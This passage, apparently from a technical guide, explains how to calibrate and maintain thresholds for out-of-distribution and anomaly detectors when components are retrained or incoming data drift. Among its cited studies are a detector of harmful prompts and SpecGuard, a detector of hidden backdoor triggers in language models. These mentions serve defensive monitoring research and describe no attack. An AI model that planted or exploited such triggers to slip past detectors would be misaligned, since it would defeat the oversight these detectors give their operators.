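- **ID acceptance by component.** With 500 ID inputs, a component's measured rate has a standard error of about 1 point, so 90% instead of 95% is clear evidence of a problem. With 50 inputs, the standard error is 3 points and the same result could be chance.
- **Score histograms by component.** The aligned ID scores should agree near the threshold, not only at the center.
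- **Share of accepted OOD inputs.** In the earlier example with components A and B, A received half of the OOD inputs but supplied 93% of those that the raw threshold accepted. A high share can also mean that a component is simply weak, so its own AUROC should be checked too.
- **Gap from separately tuned thresholds.** Set a threshold for each component that accepts 95% of its own ID inputs, and compare total OOD acceptance with that of the shared threshold. A large increase under the shared threshold points to poor alignment. If the two totals are both high and nearly equal, the scores themselves are the problem. The shared threshold can also do slightly better, because equal ID rejection is not always optimal.

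In *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026), a single threshold accepted 99% of all scores from known kinds of tissue. Histograms by class showed that it rejected almost no healthy samples but a significant fraction of samples with known abnormalities, whose scores had a different distribution. The paper therefore uses a separate threshold for each predicted class.

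Testing each component with its own threshold can also hide a mismatch. Guo, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute-Unified Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Class-Agnostic Distribution Alignment*, criticize this practice in industrial inspection, where one model may look for defects in many kinds of product. Detailed textures produce higher anomaly scores than plain surfaces even without defects, and several existing methods did noticeably worse when all products shared a threshold.

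The method predicts the typical mean and maximum score for a normal version of each image, then uses these to align the image's scores without needing a product label. The predictor is trained with added noise because it might otherwise learn to predict the high scores of a defective image, and the alignment would then remove the evidence of the defect. With all products mixed, AUROC was 98.6%, compared with 91.4% for the previous best method. Some of this gain may come from other differences between the two systems.

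### When the system changes

A new version of a component can have the same accuracy and a different score level. The following changes call for refitting:

| Change | What to refit |
|---|---|
| Retrained or replaced component | Its alignment, then the shared threshold |
| New classes in a shared network | Every component's alignment, then the threshold |
| New temperature or numerical precision | The affected component's alignment, then the threshold |
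| New routing rule | The alignment of every component whose inputs change, then the threshold |
| Shifted ID data | All alignments and the threshold, with recent data |
| New target for false alarms | The threshold only |

Rescoring a fixed set of a few hundred stored ID inputs after each update shows whether changes to the software or the models have affected the scores. After a switch to lower numerical precision, this comparison may show that refitting is unnecessary. The stored inputs should include the classes added in earlier updates, because TOOD's results show that old classes can drift while their accuracy stays high.

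Changing a temperature without changing the threshold can be especially harmful. Solkhan and colleagues counted a cough as detected when their classifier's probability exceeded 0.7. They then fitted a temperature of 8.57 to correct the classifier's overconfidence, and recall fell sharply at the old threshold. With two classes, a probability of 0.7 after this scaling corresponds to 0.9993 before it, so the rule had become far stricter. They lowered the threshold to 0.54, which corresponds to about 0.80 on the original scale.

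With the new temperature and threshold, precision rose from 50.6% to 59.9% and recall fell from 82.8% to 70.2%. A single temperature cannot reorder the outputs of a two-class classifier, so raising the original threshold from 0.7 to 0.80 would have had the same effect. On a second dataset the fitted temperature was 3.62, so a temperature fitted on one dataset should not be reused on another.

### When the data change

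Testing on stored inputs cannot detect a change in the data the system receives. Such changes often make thresholds fail even when the score still works. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds on 200 curated prompts so that a detector would flag 5% of harmless requests to language models. It flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless requests from real users, though chance could explain a rate of only about 9%. Recalibrating on real requests brought the rate back near 5%.

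*SpecGuard* (2026) reports a similar shift in a detector of hidden triggers in language models. The detector's score on normal inputs averaged about 0.68 for summaries and 0.83 for math problems. The score still separated normal from triggered inputs on each task, with an AUROC of 87.4% on summaries, the harder case. But a threshold fitted to math problems would flag many normal summaries.

A conservative threshold may still meet its error limit on new data. *CARE* (2026), a safety check for medical summaries, transferred thresholds between datasets and stayed within its 15% error limit in 19 of 20 cases, with an error of 15.5% in the other. The original thresholds had left a wide margin below the limit, which absorbed most of the shift. They were inefficient on the new data, however, so the paper still recommends recalibrating for each new domain.

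Without labels, the most useful signals are each component's flag rate, share of the inputs and score histogram, all compared with the calibration data. They can reveal a change but not its cause. Suppose the flag rate doubles from 5% to 10%. The ID data may have shifted so that false alarms doubled, or 5.9% of inputs may now be OOD, with the detector catching 90% of them. Inspecting 20 flagged inputs will usually distinguish these cases, because about half would be OOD in the second case and none in the first.

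Balachandran (2026) proves in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* that some such cases can't be distinguished without labels. Suppose 5% of inputs are OOD and look exactly like the most unusual 10% of ID inputs. These two groups make up 5% + 9.5% = 14.5% of the stream. ID data alone could produce the same stream after a shift that made unusual inputs more common. A detector that must keep false alarms below 10% in that case can flag at most 10/14.5 = 69% of these inputs. Because it can't tell which are OOD, it also catches at most 69% of the OOD inputs.

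Balachandran also measured how far the false-alarm rate can depart from its target when the threshold is fixed. Across 96 combinations of data and network, thresholds set on ID training data for a 10% false-alarm rate gave a rate of 19.4% on test data. Some of the excess may come from calibrating on training data, not from a change over time. Correcting the mean of the scores removed none of the excess. Correcting both mean and variance removed about 75% of it with ideal estimates, but only 38% with estimates from the incoming data. A monitor that tracks only the average score could therefore miss a shift that nearly doubles the false alarms.

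The paper's own method recalibrates without labels by estimating an upper limit u on the share of OOD inputs and flagging at most α × (1 − u) of the stream. Even if every flagged input were ID, false alarms would stay within α. In the cases affected by drift, false alarms averaged 4.2% at a target of 10%, and the median detection rate was 67% of what an ideally calibrated threshold achieved. The method becomes much weaker when OOD inputs are common. If half of the stream is OOD, at the same 10% target, it flags at most 5% of all inputs, so it catches at most a tenth of the OOD ones.

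Letting a detector update itself from its own decisions is riskier. Balachandran tested detectors that store suspicious inputs as examples of OOD data. When OOD inputs were rare and arrived in bursts, more than 90% of the stored examples were ID, and AUROC averaged 16 points lower than when the same detector was left unchanged.

Recalibrating only on accepted inputs causes a slower version of the same problem. Each round discards the lowest 5% of ID scores and sets a new threshold that rejects 5% of the rest. By the fifth threshold, the detector rejects 22.6% of the original ID inputs, the same total as five independent stages. Recalibration data should therefore come from a random sample of all recent inputs, including flagged ones. People need to label the sample and remove the OOD inputs before refitting the alignment or the threshold.
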